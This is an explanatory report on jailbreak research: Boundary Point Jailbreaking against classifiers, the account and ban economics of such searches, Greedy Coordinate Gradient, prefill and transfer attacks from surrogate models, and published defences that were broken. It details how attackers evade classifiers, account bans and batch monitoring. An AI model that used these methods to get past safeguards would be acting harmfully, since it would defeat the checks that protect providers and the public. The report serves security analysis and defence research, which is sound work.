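BPJ makes random edits to text placed in front of a harmful question and keeps the edits that get more test questions past the classifier. It starts with test questions so garbled that the classifier lets many through, then restores the original wording as the added text improves. At each stage it looks for "boundary points", test questions that some of its current candidate texts get past the classifier and others don't, because only these show which candidate is better.

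The value of boundary points follows from how much a yes-or-no answer can tell anyone. If a share p of queries gets through, each answer carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is 1 bit when half the queries get through and about 0.08 bits when only 1% do. A search that stays near the boundary can therefore learn about twelve times as much per query as one in which the classifier blocks 99 inputs out of 100. In the test on the simple classifier, BPJ was about five times faster than a version that used garbled questions but no boundary points. Adding random text without learning from the results never succeeded.

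In November 2025, Davies and colleagues ran BPJ against the Constitutional Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier for GPT-5, both of which screened for biological misuse. The attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries and about $330, and the attack on OpenAI's took 800,000 queries and about $210. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had worked on its system. OpenAI confirmed the same for automated attacks that did not start from a human-written jailbreak.

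The researchers then added the finished text to the start of biological questions that the search had not used, and graded the answers. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, explains that the grader checked each answer against a rubric listing the specific technical details a useful answer should contain. The scores started at 0% on both systems.

| System | Average rubric score | Average of the best score in 50 tries per question |
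|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Constitutional Classifiers, with basic follow-up prompting | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 75.6% | 94.3% |

These are rubric scores, not success rates. An average of 25.5% means that answers earned about a quarter of the available marks, whether all were thin or a few were detailed and most were useless. The averages also exclude empty responses, and including them would lower the figures. The researchers used different questions for the two companies, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5 was easier to break.

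The researchers also ran BPJ from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, which an ordinary attacker would not have. BPJ attacked only the classifiers, and a person had to find a separate jailbreak to stop the main model from refusing, although AISI says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop. The method took months of research. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help, and AISI has withheld some of the details from the public.

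Both companies have since developed measures against BPJ, so the same search might cost more today or fail. Davies and colleagues did not test classifiers whose verdicts vary at random, and that variation would make each verdict less informative.

Repairs can also make the results of an attacker's search useless. With the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's own search found, GPT-5.6 solved 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks while its safeguards were active, and 0% after OpenAI added further protections.

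### Money, time and flags

The Anthropic attack used 660,000 queries and cost $330, or $0.0005 per query. The OpenAI attack cost about half as much per query. Both searches cost far less than months of a skilled researcher's salary. But few attackers could repeat these attacks from an ordinary account, because BPJ triggers many flags and the provider would probably ban the account long before the search finished.

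A rough calculation shows how many accounts the search would use up:

accounts needed = queries × share flagged ÷ flags tolerated per account

If the provider flags half of the queries and bans an account after 100 flags, the Anthropic attack needs 660,000 × 0.5 ÷ 100, or 3,300 accounts. Only the number of queries comes from the experiment, and the other two inputs are assumptions. Half is a reasonable guess for the share flagged, since queries near the boundary should get through about half the time. The real share could well be higher, because BPJ also uses queries to find boundary points, and the classifier may block many of those.

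| Flags tolerated per account (assumed) | Accounts for 660,000 queries | Accounts for 800,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 400 |
| 100 | 3,300 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 33,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 330,000 | 400,000 |

The number of accounts needed depends mostly on the tolerance, which is the input outsiders know least about. The share of queries flagged matters less. With a tolerance of 100, the Anthropic attack needs 660 accounts if the classifier flags 10% of queries and 5,940 if it flags 90%.

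Bans do much less to stop the older methods. PAIR needed about 121 queries per success on GPT-4, counting queries spent on failed attempts. Even if the provider flagged every query and tolerated only 10 flags per account, the attacker would need 13 accounts. An outsider would therefore not need thousands of accounts to attack a target as weakly defended as GPT-4 was in those tests.

Rate limits slow an attack. At one query per second, 660,000 queries take just under eight days, and at one per minute they take 458 days. But if half of the queries are flagged and an account is banned after 100 flags, each account can send only 200 queries, which takes a little over three hours even at one per minute. Under these assumptions, bans stop an account well before rate limits delay it much.

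The insurer would probably notice such a search in its claims traffic, since 660,000 messages come to about 1,800 a day even when spread over a whole year. The attacker might instead buy access to the same model directly from its provider and do most of the work there, without the insurer's system prompt and tools. The figure of 660,000 is also probably a large overestimate for this kind of target, unless the insurer has added a strong classifier of its own. The classifiers in AISI's test looked for biological misuse and would not flag a request to approve a claim.

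The formula also assumes that the provider judges each account separately. Batch-level monitoring looks for patterns across many exchanges or accounts, so the provider may notice that thousands of accounts are sending variations of the same strange text. Suppose it links the accounts and bans them all after 10,000 flags in total, another assumed figure. If half the queries are flagged, the search ends after 20,000 queries, 3% of the way through, however many accounts the attacker has. AISI recommends batch-level monitoring for the same reason, and doubts that better classifiers alone will stop BPJ if they still check one exchange at a time.

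### What providers do with flagged accounts

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 safety report describes the company's enforcement but gives no number that could go into the formula. An account that reaches certain risk thresholds may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. Depending on the case, OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for a vetted-access programme, remove access to sensitive abilities, or suspend or ban the account. The thresholds differ between products and change over time.

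OpenAI can't set its tolerance for flags close to zero, because classifiers also flag innocent people. Someone who tests a company's network for weaknesses may ask the same questions as someone who wants to break into it. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for this reason. Its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as those for earlier models, but they also block more legitimate work. Banning people after one or two flags would make BPJ almost impossible to run from ordinary accounts, but the provider would also lose many honest customers.

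Enforcement is harder when the attacker reaches the model through another company. Messages to the insurer's assistant may all reach the provider under the insurer's account. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole company. If the insurer doesn't use this optional feature, OpenAI sees flags on the insurer's account but can't tell which claimant caused them, and the insurer would have to find out.

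### How far bans would stop a state

A criminal working alone would struggle to open 3,300 accounts and replace them as they closed. A state has money and staff, and recent events suggest that a large organisation can get that many accounts.

The evidence comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers do this legitimately with their own models, but competitors can also do it to copy abilities without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese AI companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. When Anthropic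 banned an account, a new one took its place.

These campaigns sent about 24 times as many queries as BPJ needed against Constitutional Classifiers, and used about seven times as many accounts as the 3,300 in the calculation. Even the 33,000 accounts needed at a tolerance of 10 flags would not be far above the number Anthropic describes. At an invented price of $50 per replacement account, 3,300 accounts would cost $165,000, which would rule out most amateurs but is a small sum for an intelligence service.

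The comparison has a serious weakness, because a distillation query usually looks like ordinary work, such as a request to analyse some data, and becomes suspicious only when thousands of similar ones arrive together, whereas BPJ's queries set off a classifier individually. The fraudulent accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, but a campaign that kept triggering the biological classifiers would probably attract Anthropic's attention much sooner. The campaigns are good evidence that an organisation can obtain accounts in large numbers, but not of how long those accounts would last in a BPJ search.

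Anthropic also has an interest in how people read the episode, since the same post uses it to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips. The dispute began before the post. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that similar allegations followed the release of a DeepSeek model in 2025, were rebutted, and later resurfaced.

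Anthropic detected the campaigns, but too late to prevent the copying. It found MiniMax's campaign while the company was still collecting data and had not yet released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. By the time Anthropic published its account, the three companies had collected 16 million exchanges. A BPJ search needs only a small fraction of that number, so it might finish before a provider that acts this slowly could stop it.

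Javaheri and colleagues reached a conclusion about distillation similar to AISI's about jailbreaks. Providers try to protect a model's reasoning by showing customers only a summary. The researchers had a weaker model expand such summaries into approximate reasoning and trained a small model on the result. After reinforcement learning, the small model had improved about as much as one trained on the full reasoning. Protecting each answer separately therefore did little, and the researchers suggest that batch-level defences could work better.

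A state can probably afford the accounts it needs, and the greater danger is that the provider links them. Under the assumptions above, the attacker loses 200 queries when the provider bans one account, but linking the accounts could end the search and expose who is behind it. Anthropic says it attributed each distillation campaign to a particular company with high confidence and traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. An intelligence service would presumably take more care than a commercial laboratory, but it would also have more to lose if a provider identified it months before the operation.

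## What do the weights add to the search for an attack?

Even with unlimited accounts to replace banned ones, an attacker without the weights has to guess which change to an input might help, and a bare refusal gives almost no hint. Someone with the weights can use gradient-based search, which calculates roughly how much each possible change would help. This is the main technical reason to expect stolen weights to make attacks easier.

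The expectation that weights help an attacker comes from image classifiers, systems that decide what a picture shows. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that simple gradient methods, which needed little computation, broke the defences of these classifiers far more effectively than any person could. MITRE's judgement that attacks work best with full access to the target also concerns systems of this kind. Early gradient attacks had much less of an advantage on language models, although newer ones are stronger.

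### How Greedy Coordinate Gradient works

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known gradient attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG adds a short string of text to a request and changes the string step by step until the model is likely to comply.

The search needs a score to improve. GCG uses the probability that the model's reply begins with words the attacker has chosen, normally words that agree to the request, which for the bookshop's assistant might be "Certainly, the novel ends with". A model that has written such an opening will probably go on to give the answer. Targeting a complete answer would work less well, because many different answers would be acceptable and the attacker may not know any of them.

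Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If x is the whole input and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the chosen opening, GCG tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(x) = −ln p(y₁ | x) − ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − ln p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})

A loss of 6.9 means the model would write the opening in about one of every 1,000 replies, and a loss of 0.7 means it would do so in about half.

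An attacker working on a picture can darken every pixel very slightly, check that the classifier has become a little less sure, and repeat. Text doesn't allow such small steps, because each position holds one token or another, with nothing halfway between "claim" and "clam". GCG gets around this with an approximation. Inside the model, the token at each position is a long list of zeros with a single one, which marks the token that is there. The gradient treats these entries as if they could vary smoothly. For every position i and every token v, it gives the rate g(i, v) at which the loss would change as the entry for v grew. Replacing the current token u with v should then have roughly this effect:

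change in L ≈ g(i, v) − g(i, u)

If g is 0.2 for the old token and −1.1 for the new one, the predicted change is −1.3, which would make the chosen opening about 3.7 times as likely.

The gradient's estimate is reliable only for tiny changes, and swapping a whole token is a large one, so the estimate can be badly wrong. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising tokens for each position. It picks some of the shortlisted swaps at random, runs the model on each to measure the real loss, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

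### Two million possible changes

If the added string has 20 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000, there are 20 × 100,000, or 2 million, ways to change a single token. There are 10^100 possible strings, too many for anyone to try them all.

To get the gradient, the thief runs the model once on the input and then makes one backward pass, a calculation that works back from the loss to the input. That single pass gives a rough ranking of all 2 million changes. An outsider who learns only whether the service blocked an input gets at most one bit of information about one change. At one query per second, the outsider would need 23 days to test every change once, and that would complete only the first step of the search. GCG takes 500 steps. (Boundary Point Jailbreaking avoids testing every change, but still needed 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers.)

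The gradient also takes little computing. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents design such searches, counts a backward pass as twice the work of an ordinary run of the model. GCG checks 512 changes per step by running the model on them, which requires no gradient, so the gradient accounts for less than 1% of the computing.

The count exaggerates the thief's advantage, however, because an outsider doesn't need to consider 2 million changes one by one, most of which produce nonsense. A person or a language model that rewords a request, as in PAIR, chooses from far fewer and better options, and usually gets back a whole reply instead of one bit.

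### Early gradient attacks and their rivals

Access to gradients doesn't guarantee success. Zou and colleagues tested four gradient methods by trying to make models write 100 harmful sentences word for word. GCG succeeded with 88% of the sentences on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an older method that differs from GCG mainly in choosing which position to change before it compares tokens, succeeded with 25% and 3%. The other two methods never succeeded.

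GCG did better when any harmful answer counted as a success. Zou and colleagues optimised one string for 25 harmful requests to Llama 2, and it also worked on 84% of 100 new requests. Some of their strings worked on commercial models whose weights they didn't have. For requests that still failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one, and nearly all of them then worked.

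Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, attacked models without using gradients. They placed each request in a template they had written and added a string, as GCG does. They then changed parts of the string at random and kept a change if it made the model more likely to begin its reply with a chosen word. This method needs the target's token probabilities but no other information from inside the model.

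With a language model as judge, they reported success on all 50 of their harmful requests for every model they attacked this way, including GPT-4o and three sizes of Llama 2. The best earlier results they list for the Llama 2 models were 92%, 30% and 38%, though some of those came from different requests and judges. They also reached 100% on R2D2, a model trained specifically to resist GCG. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template alone was enough, so human-written text replaced some of the search that GCG does with gradients.

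Methods without gradients can also be faster. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024) introduced BEAST, which builds a string one token at a time from tokens with high probability under the model and keeps the most promising versions. It was reportedly 25 to 65 times as fast as gradient-based attacks. According to *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on optimising prompts, BEAST is faster because it needs only ordinary runs of the model, with no backward passes. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the success rates.

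### Twelve defences against four kinds of attacker

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested gradient attacks and three alternatives on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all.

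Besides GCG, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, which received a score for each text it proposed. They also ran a search in which one language model rewrote promising earlier attempts and another scored the results, using up to 800 queries per case. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows the results of the automated attacks. For the detectors, which are classifiers, the protected model is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

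| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from its instructions | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95% or more |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | As above | GCG | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Extra training against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
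| StruQ | Extra training against injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Extra training against injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Detector | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
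| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, often against a fixed list of old attacks. The table is a poor guide to which defence is best, because the tests differed between defences, but it does show that attackers can break nearly all of them without gradients. The extra success against MELON came from a description of the defence, which a thief would not find in the model's weights.

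The search attack did less well against GPT-5 Mini, succeeding in 75% of cases with no defence and in 47% to 81% with various defences. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs per case would raise these figures.

"The Attacker Moves Second" calls current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommends methods that work directly on text. Its own evidence for this is limited, because it tested the gradient attack GCG against only one defence, RPO, where GCG did almost as well as reinforcement learning. The judgement is based more on other research, in which gradient attacks have been slow, have needed a lot of computing power and tuning, and have regularly done worse than skilled people.

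People also did best in this study. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attack attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. That compares the combined results of many people with a single run of a program. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

### Exact probabilities and unlimited trials

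Several attacks in the table avoided gradients but used other information from the weights. The reinforcement-learning attacks based their scores, wholly or partly, on the probability the target model assigned to a particular reply. A thief can calculate this probability for any reply, whereas OpenAI, for example, has restricted the token probabilities that customers receive. The results therefore show that attackers can do without gradients, but not that they could do equally well with only a customer's access to the model.

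Probabilities are useful because they show progress that is too small to see in the replies. Suppose the model would pay a false claim once in a million attempts, and a change to the letter raises this to twice in a million. The loss falls by ln 2, or about 0.69, and the thief can measure that by running the model once on each version. An outsider who sees only replies would have to send each version many millions of times to notice the difference.

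The thief can also watch everything the copy does, including its reasoning and the tools it tries to call. Participants in the competition could likewise watch the agent reason and call tools. But someone who posts a claim letter to the insurer may learn only whether the money arrives. An outsider can narrow this gap by renting the same model and building an imitation of the insurer's assistant around it, though the provider may hide some of the model's reasoning.

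The search attack in that study usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, so running it longer would not have helped much. Restarting it many times probably would have, since results varied a lot between runs, and a thief can restart it as often as the hardware allows. Unlimited trials would help Best-of-N more, because it keeps improving with more attempts.

These methods may also suit a thief with limited hardware. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that working from probabilities takes less memory than computing gradients, which matters if the thief can barely fit the stolen model onto the available chips.

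### Gradient attacks designed by AI agents

Nasr and colleagues used the original version of GCG, published two years earlier. The results in *Claudini* suggest that this underestimates what gradients can do. In that study, coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, had a library of 33 published attack algorithms with their results, a scoring program and a fixed amount of computing per trial. Each agent wrote a new algorithm, tested it, read the result and tried again, for about 100 rounds. The agents wrote programs that search for attack text, but never wrote the text themselves.

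One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that judges whether messages are harmful. The agents developed their algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers then ran the algorithms on 40 others. The best published algorithm got 47.5% of those 40 requests past the model. The agents' best algorithms from two runs got 75% and 80% past it.

The other main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, the model in the table above with extra training against prompt injection. The researchers hid an injection in untrusted material attached to 50 ordinary tasks, and the injection had to make the model output one chosen word. The best agent-designed algorithms succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best published algorithm after automatic tuning. Each attack was limited to 10^18 arithmetic operations, which an A100 chip could do in about an hour at peak speed.

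The agents had developed these algorithms on three smaller, unrelated models. A thief could also prepare the method on public models before the theft and use the stolen weights only for the final search. The thief wouldn't need a closed model to write the algorithms, since Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did about as well as Claude.

Nasr and colleagues' search attack, which used no gradients, had already beaten the same defence in 96% of cases, with a median of 37 queries per success. The attack aimed to make an agent carry out harmful actions with its tools, so the two results are not directly comparable. But gradients could have added only a few percentage points to its success rate against this defence.

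A harder test shows a much bigger difference. *Claudini* had each algorithm try to make a model write ten tokens chosen at random. The table gives the average loss on five open models, where lower is better.

| Algorithm | Uses gradients | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, adapted | No | 15.73 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search, adapted | No | 12.33 |
| A genetic algorithm, the best method without gradients | No | 10.51 |
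| GCG | Yes | 4.43 |
| Best published algorithm | Yes | 3.23 |
| Best published algorithm after automatic tuning | Yes | 2.51 |
| Best agent-designed algorithms | Yes | 1.85 |

Most of the better algorithms used gradients, though the worst score, 17.77, also came from a gradient method. The test put methods without gradients at a disadvantage, because the researchers removed the templates, judges and other aids that make those methods work as jailbreaks. That is why the random search that reached 100% on real jailbreak requests did so badly here. No argument or role-play leads naturally to ten random tokens, so the test measured only how well each method searched.

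Because the added string was longer than the target, one agent, GPT-5.5, was able to put the target itself into the string. On one of the models, this gave a lower loss than the best Claude-designed algorithm (0.04 against 0.26). The researchers excluded this method from the main comparison because they wanted better search algorithms. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, it did worse than the best tuned published algorithm.

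A thief would therefore gain most from gradients when the attack needs an exact, unnatural output or when the model is strongly trained to resist ordinary persuasion. The insurer's assistant approves claims every day, so a plausible letter may be all an attacker needs. *Claudini* doesn't settle how large the gain would be, because it tested neither human attackers nor methods such as PAIR. It describes its results as no "step change in jailbreak strength" and notes that the new algorithms need gradient access to the target.

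### Which techniques carry over to the victim

The thief can influence the insurer's assistant only through what it reads, so several white-box techniques work on the stolen copy alone.

| Technique | What it changes | Does it work on the insurer's assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the copy | The copy's weights | No |
| Editing activations, the values the model computes as it runs | The copy's calculation | No |
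| Changing the numbers that stand for the input | The copy's input, in a form that services don't accept | No |
| Forcing the start of a reply | The copy's output | Only if the service lets the attacker write the start of the reply |
| Gradient-based search over text | The text of the input | Yes, if the text reaches the model intact |
| Random or model-written changes, scored with the copy's probabilities | The text of the input | Yes, on the same condition |

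Prefilling is the clearest example of the difference. Whoever runs a model can write the first words of its reply and have the model continue from there. Safety training mostly teaches a model to begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so a reply that already begins with agreement tends to continue that way.

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested attacks in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. The tests covered 50 open-weight models and 179 harmful requests, using 23 ways of writing the opening with five versions of each. An answer counted as a success only if two judge models both rated it strongly helpful. When the attacker could try every opening, the attack succeeded on close to 100% of requests for nearly all of the large recent models, and on 75% for the most resistant,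 Qwen3-Next Thinking.

Closed services have sometimes offered the same control. In 2024, Anthropic let customers write the start of Claude's reply, and Andriushchenko and colleagues combined this with their template to reach a 100% attack success rate on several Claude models. But only the company that sends requests to the model has this control, so the insurer could have written the first words of its assistant's reply but a claimant could not. Likewise, when a provider retrains a model for another customer, the insurer's version doesn't change.

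GCG searches for an input that makes the model write the agreeable opening itself. This has much the same effect as prefilling, but the attacker needs to control only the input, so the attack can carry over to the deployed system. A thief has to do this search to attack the insurer, but can prefill to get forbidden answers from the copy.

The thief can also study the copy's internal workings to write better inputs. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) traces GCG's success to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input against each other. Just before the reply begins, the added string dominates the model's attention and crowds out the request. Strings that work on many requests do this more strongly. When the researchers steered the search towards strings with this effect, it found ones that work on more requests. Measuring attention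 requires the weights, but the finished string can be entered as ordinary input.

A string that works on the stolen copy can still fail against the real system. GCG's strings often look like gibberish, so a clerk or a detector might notice one in a claim letter. The service also splits the submitted text into tokens again, and if these differ from the tokens the search used, the model receives a different input from the one that worked on the copy. The thief can check for this before sending anything, because the rules for splitting text normally come with the model.

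## Is an exact copy better than a similar open model?

A gradient-based search needs weights, but they don't have to be the victim's. An attacker can develop an attack on a downloaded open-weight model, called a surrogate, and hope that the attack also works on the victim's system. An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was developed on. The value of stealing the weights therefore depends on how much better an exact copy is than the best surrogate the attacker can get for free.

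### Why attacks transfer and why they fail

Models from different developers share some weaknesses because they learn from similar text and go through similar safety training. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) gives an early example, using short strings that make a model fail on many different inputs. Some of the strings made sense, such as "because" for questions beginning with "why". Another model trained on the same examples would probably learn the same association, and the models in that paper did share a training dataset. Other strings were nonsense, including those for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

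A search keeps any change that lowers the loss on the surrogate, whether the change exploits a weakness that many models share or a quirk of that surrogate's weights. GCG's designers saw signs of this in 2023, when they optimised a string on four open models and tested it during the run on models they could only query. In the first half of the run, the loss fell and the string worked for more requests on the query-only models. Then the loss levelled off and the string began to work less often on those models, probably because it had become too closely fitted to the four surrogates.

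### Surrogates unrelated to the target

GCG's first results suggested that an unrelated open model might be enough to attack a deployed one. Its designers optimised strings on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and tested them on the commercial models of the time with 388 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests each model answered.

| Commercial model | Request alone | With one string | With at least one of four strings |
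|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Strings optimised on Llama models that had been trained on Claude's outputs transferred better, on average, than strings from the other surrogates. An outsider might therefore be able to improve a surrogate by training it on a closed model's replies, as in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described. But the average covers several targets, so the strings may not have worked especially well on Claude.

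Later, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested strings across 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* and found that transfer was inconsistent and depended a lot on the type of safety training. Models trained on example answers were highly susceptible, while those trained on comparisons between better and worse answers (preference optimisation) were extremely hard to jailbreak. Even strings optimised directly on the preference-optimised models rarely worked, so an exact copy would have added little to the attack. Newer search methods may overcome this resistance, since the best algorithms in *Claudini* succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign, which relies on preference optimisation to resist injections.

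#### The 95 attacks on Qwen

The best recent evidence comes from a public competition on indirect prompt injection run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They wrote text for an email, file or web page that an agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition began in the last quarter of 2025 and had further rounds up to August 2026, so the 13 models are no longer the newest.

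The researchers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and on none of the closed models. They apparently chose these from the 276 successful Qwen attacks in their test set because they had failed on the closed models, presumably to avoid publishing attacks that would work on commercial products. The 95 failures therefore don't show that the transfer rate is zero.

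The full transfer test is more informative. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them on every model that could process them.

| Model on which the attacks had worked | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
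| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |

Attacks usually transferred from robust models to weaker ones, but rarely the other way. An outsider who wants to attack the most robust model therefore needs a surrogate that is about as hard to break, and the open-weight models in the competition were generally less robust. The true transfer rates may be lower than the table suggests, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on others, and the test counted both the original and the adapted version.

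The last row also weakens the case for theft. The 44 attacks in the test set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 came from people who attacked the model without its weights and could only send text and read the agent's responses. At a success rate of 0.5%, they needed about 200 attempts per success, and an ordinary customer might not be able to make that many without being stopped. Still, anyone who can pay to use the victim's model can test on it directly and may not need a surrogate.

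### Surrogates related to the target

Many companies fine-tune a public model instead of training one from scratch, so an attacker can download a model closely related to the deployed one. Some companies say which model they started from, and researchers have identified the starting model through queries alone with over 90% accuracy.

*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who has the starting model, or base, but can't query the versions fine-tuned from it. The researchers fine-tuned eight open chat models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, separately on five datasets covering general instructions, coding and mathematics, which produced 40 versions. They used GCG to write a jailbreak for each of 100 harmful requests, and a language model judged the answers.

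They also ran GCG directly on the fine-tuned targets, as a thief with an exact copy could, and on two fixed open models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. The table averages the results for seven of the eight families, leaving out the Llama 2 7B family because its base model was one of the two fixed models.

| Where the attacker ran GCG | Average success on the fine-tuned targets |
|---|---|
| On the target itself | 50% |
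| On the target's base model | 22% |
| On two other open models | 9% |

The exact copy was more than twice as good as the base, and the base was more than twice as good as the two other models. Against the DeepSeek versions, however, the two other models did slightly better than the base (19% versus 17%).

The 22% understates how useful a base model is, because it is the share of all requests whose jailbreaks worked on both the base and the target. An attacker would discard the jailbreaks that failed on the base before sending any to the target. Dividing the success rate on the targets by the success rate on the base gives a rough estimate of the share of the remaining jailbreaks that work. For Llama 2 7B, this is 24.4% ÷ 45%, or about 54%. Across all eight families, it ranges from 36% to 56% and averages about 44%.

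Unexpectedly, strings optimised on the Llama 2 7B base model and Vicuna together worked on 40% of requests to the fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, compared with 24% for strings optimised on the base model alone. A string that has to work on two models probably relies less on features specific to either one.

#### Searching for attacks that survive fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues then designed an attack specifically for transfer. They fine-tuned several versions of the base model themselves and recorded which jailbreaks worked on both the base and the new versions. Then they trained a simple classifier to predict this from the values the base model computes as it reads a jailbreak. For models derived from Llama 2 7B, the classifier was right at least about 75% of the time when it used the later layers. It could predict transfer to a version it had not seen in training, even one specialised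 in a different kind of task. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning preserves much of a model's internal structure, including its weaknesses.

The attack, called Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), searches for text that pushes the base model's internal values in the directions associated with transfer. Without any access to the targets, it succeeded on 63% to 89% of requests, depending on the family. It did better than GCG run directly on the targets for all eight families. AutoDAN, an older method that evolves readable jailbreaks, did better than PGP on four families when run directly on the targets.

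A better search on a related model can therefore beat a weaker search on an exact copy, so a fairer comparison uses the same method on both. PGP succeeded on 87% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 70% of requests to its fine-tuned versions, so about 80% of the working jailbreaks carried over. The share was almost the same for Llama 3 8B, where PGP succeeded on 96% and 76%. With GCG, 54% carried over for Llama 2 7B and 36% for Llama 3 8B. An exact copy adds much less when attackers optimise for transfer, as PGP does.

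PGP often worked even with the wrong base model, and many of these mismatched pairs had success rates above 60%. But all of the models were small by current standards except two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, where PGP succeeded on 52% to 64% of requests. Their fine-tuning left the original weights unchanged and trained a small addition, so the targets were unusually close to their bases.

#### A defence that depends on secrecy

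The researchers also found a way for the owner to reduce transfer. Before fine-tuning, the owner secretly rearranges the base model's weights in a way that doesn't affect its outputs. Part of a model multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁, adds b₁, applies a function σ to each resulting value separately, multiplies by W₂ and adds b₂. If P is a matrix that shuffles the order of the values and Pᵀ reverses the shuffle, then

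W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The two sides always give the same result, but the weights on the left are in a different order. The full defence also rescales parts of the attention mechanism. Fine-tuning then starts from different internal values than those the attacker studied. Across four families, the defence cut PGP's average success from 75% to 25%.

The protection works only while the altered weights stay secret. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the protected model could approximately recover the secret rearrangement. A weight thief could run the search on the stolen model, so this defence would make an exact copy more valuable compared with a similar open model.

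### Partial information from the target

An attacker who has only a surrogate, not a full copy, can still learn about the target model itself in several ways. The simplest is to use the target's token probabilities to calculate GCG's loss on it. The attacker could then use the surrogate's gradients to suggest edits and the target's probabilities to choose between them.
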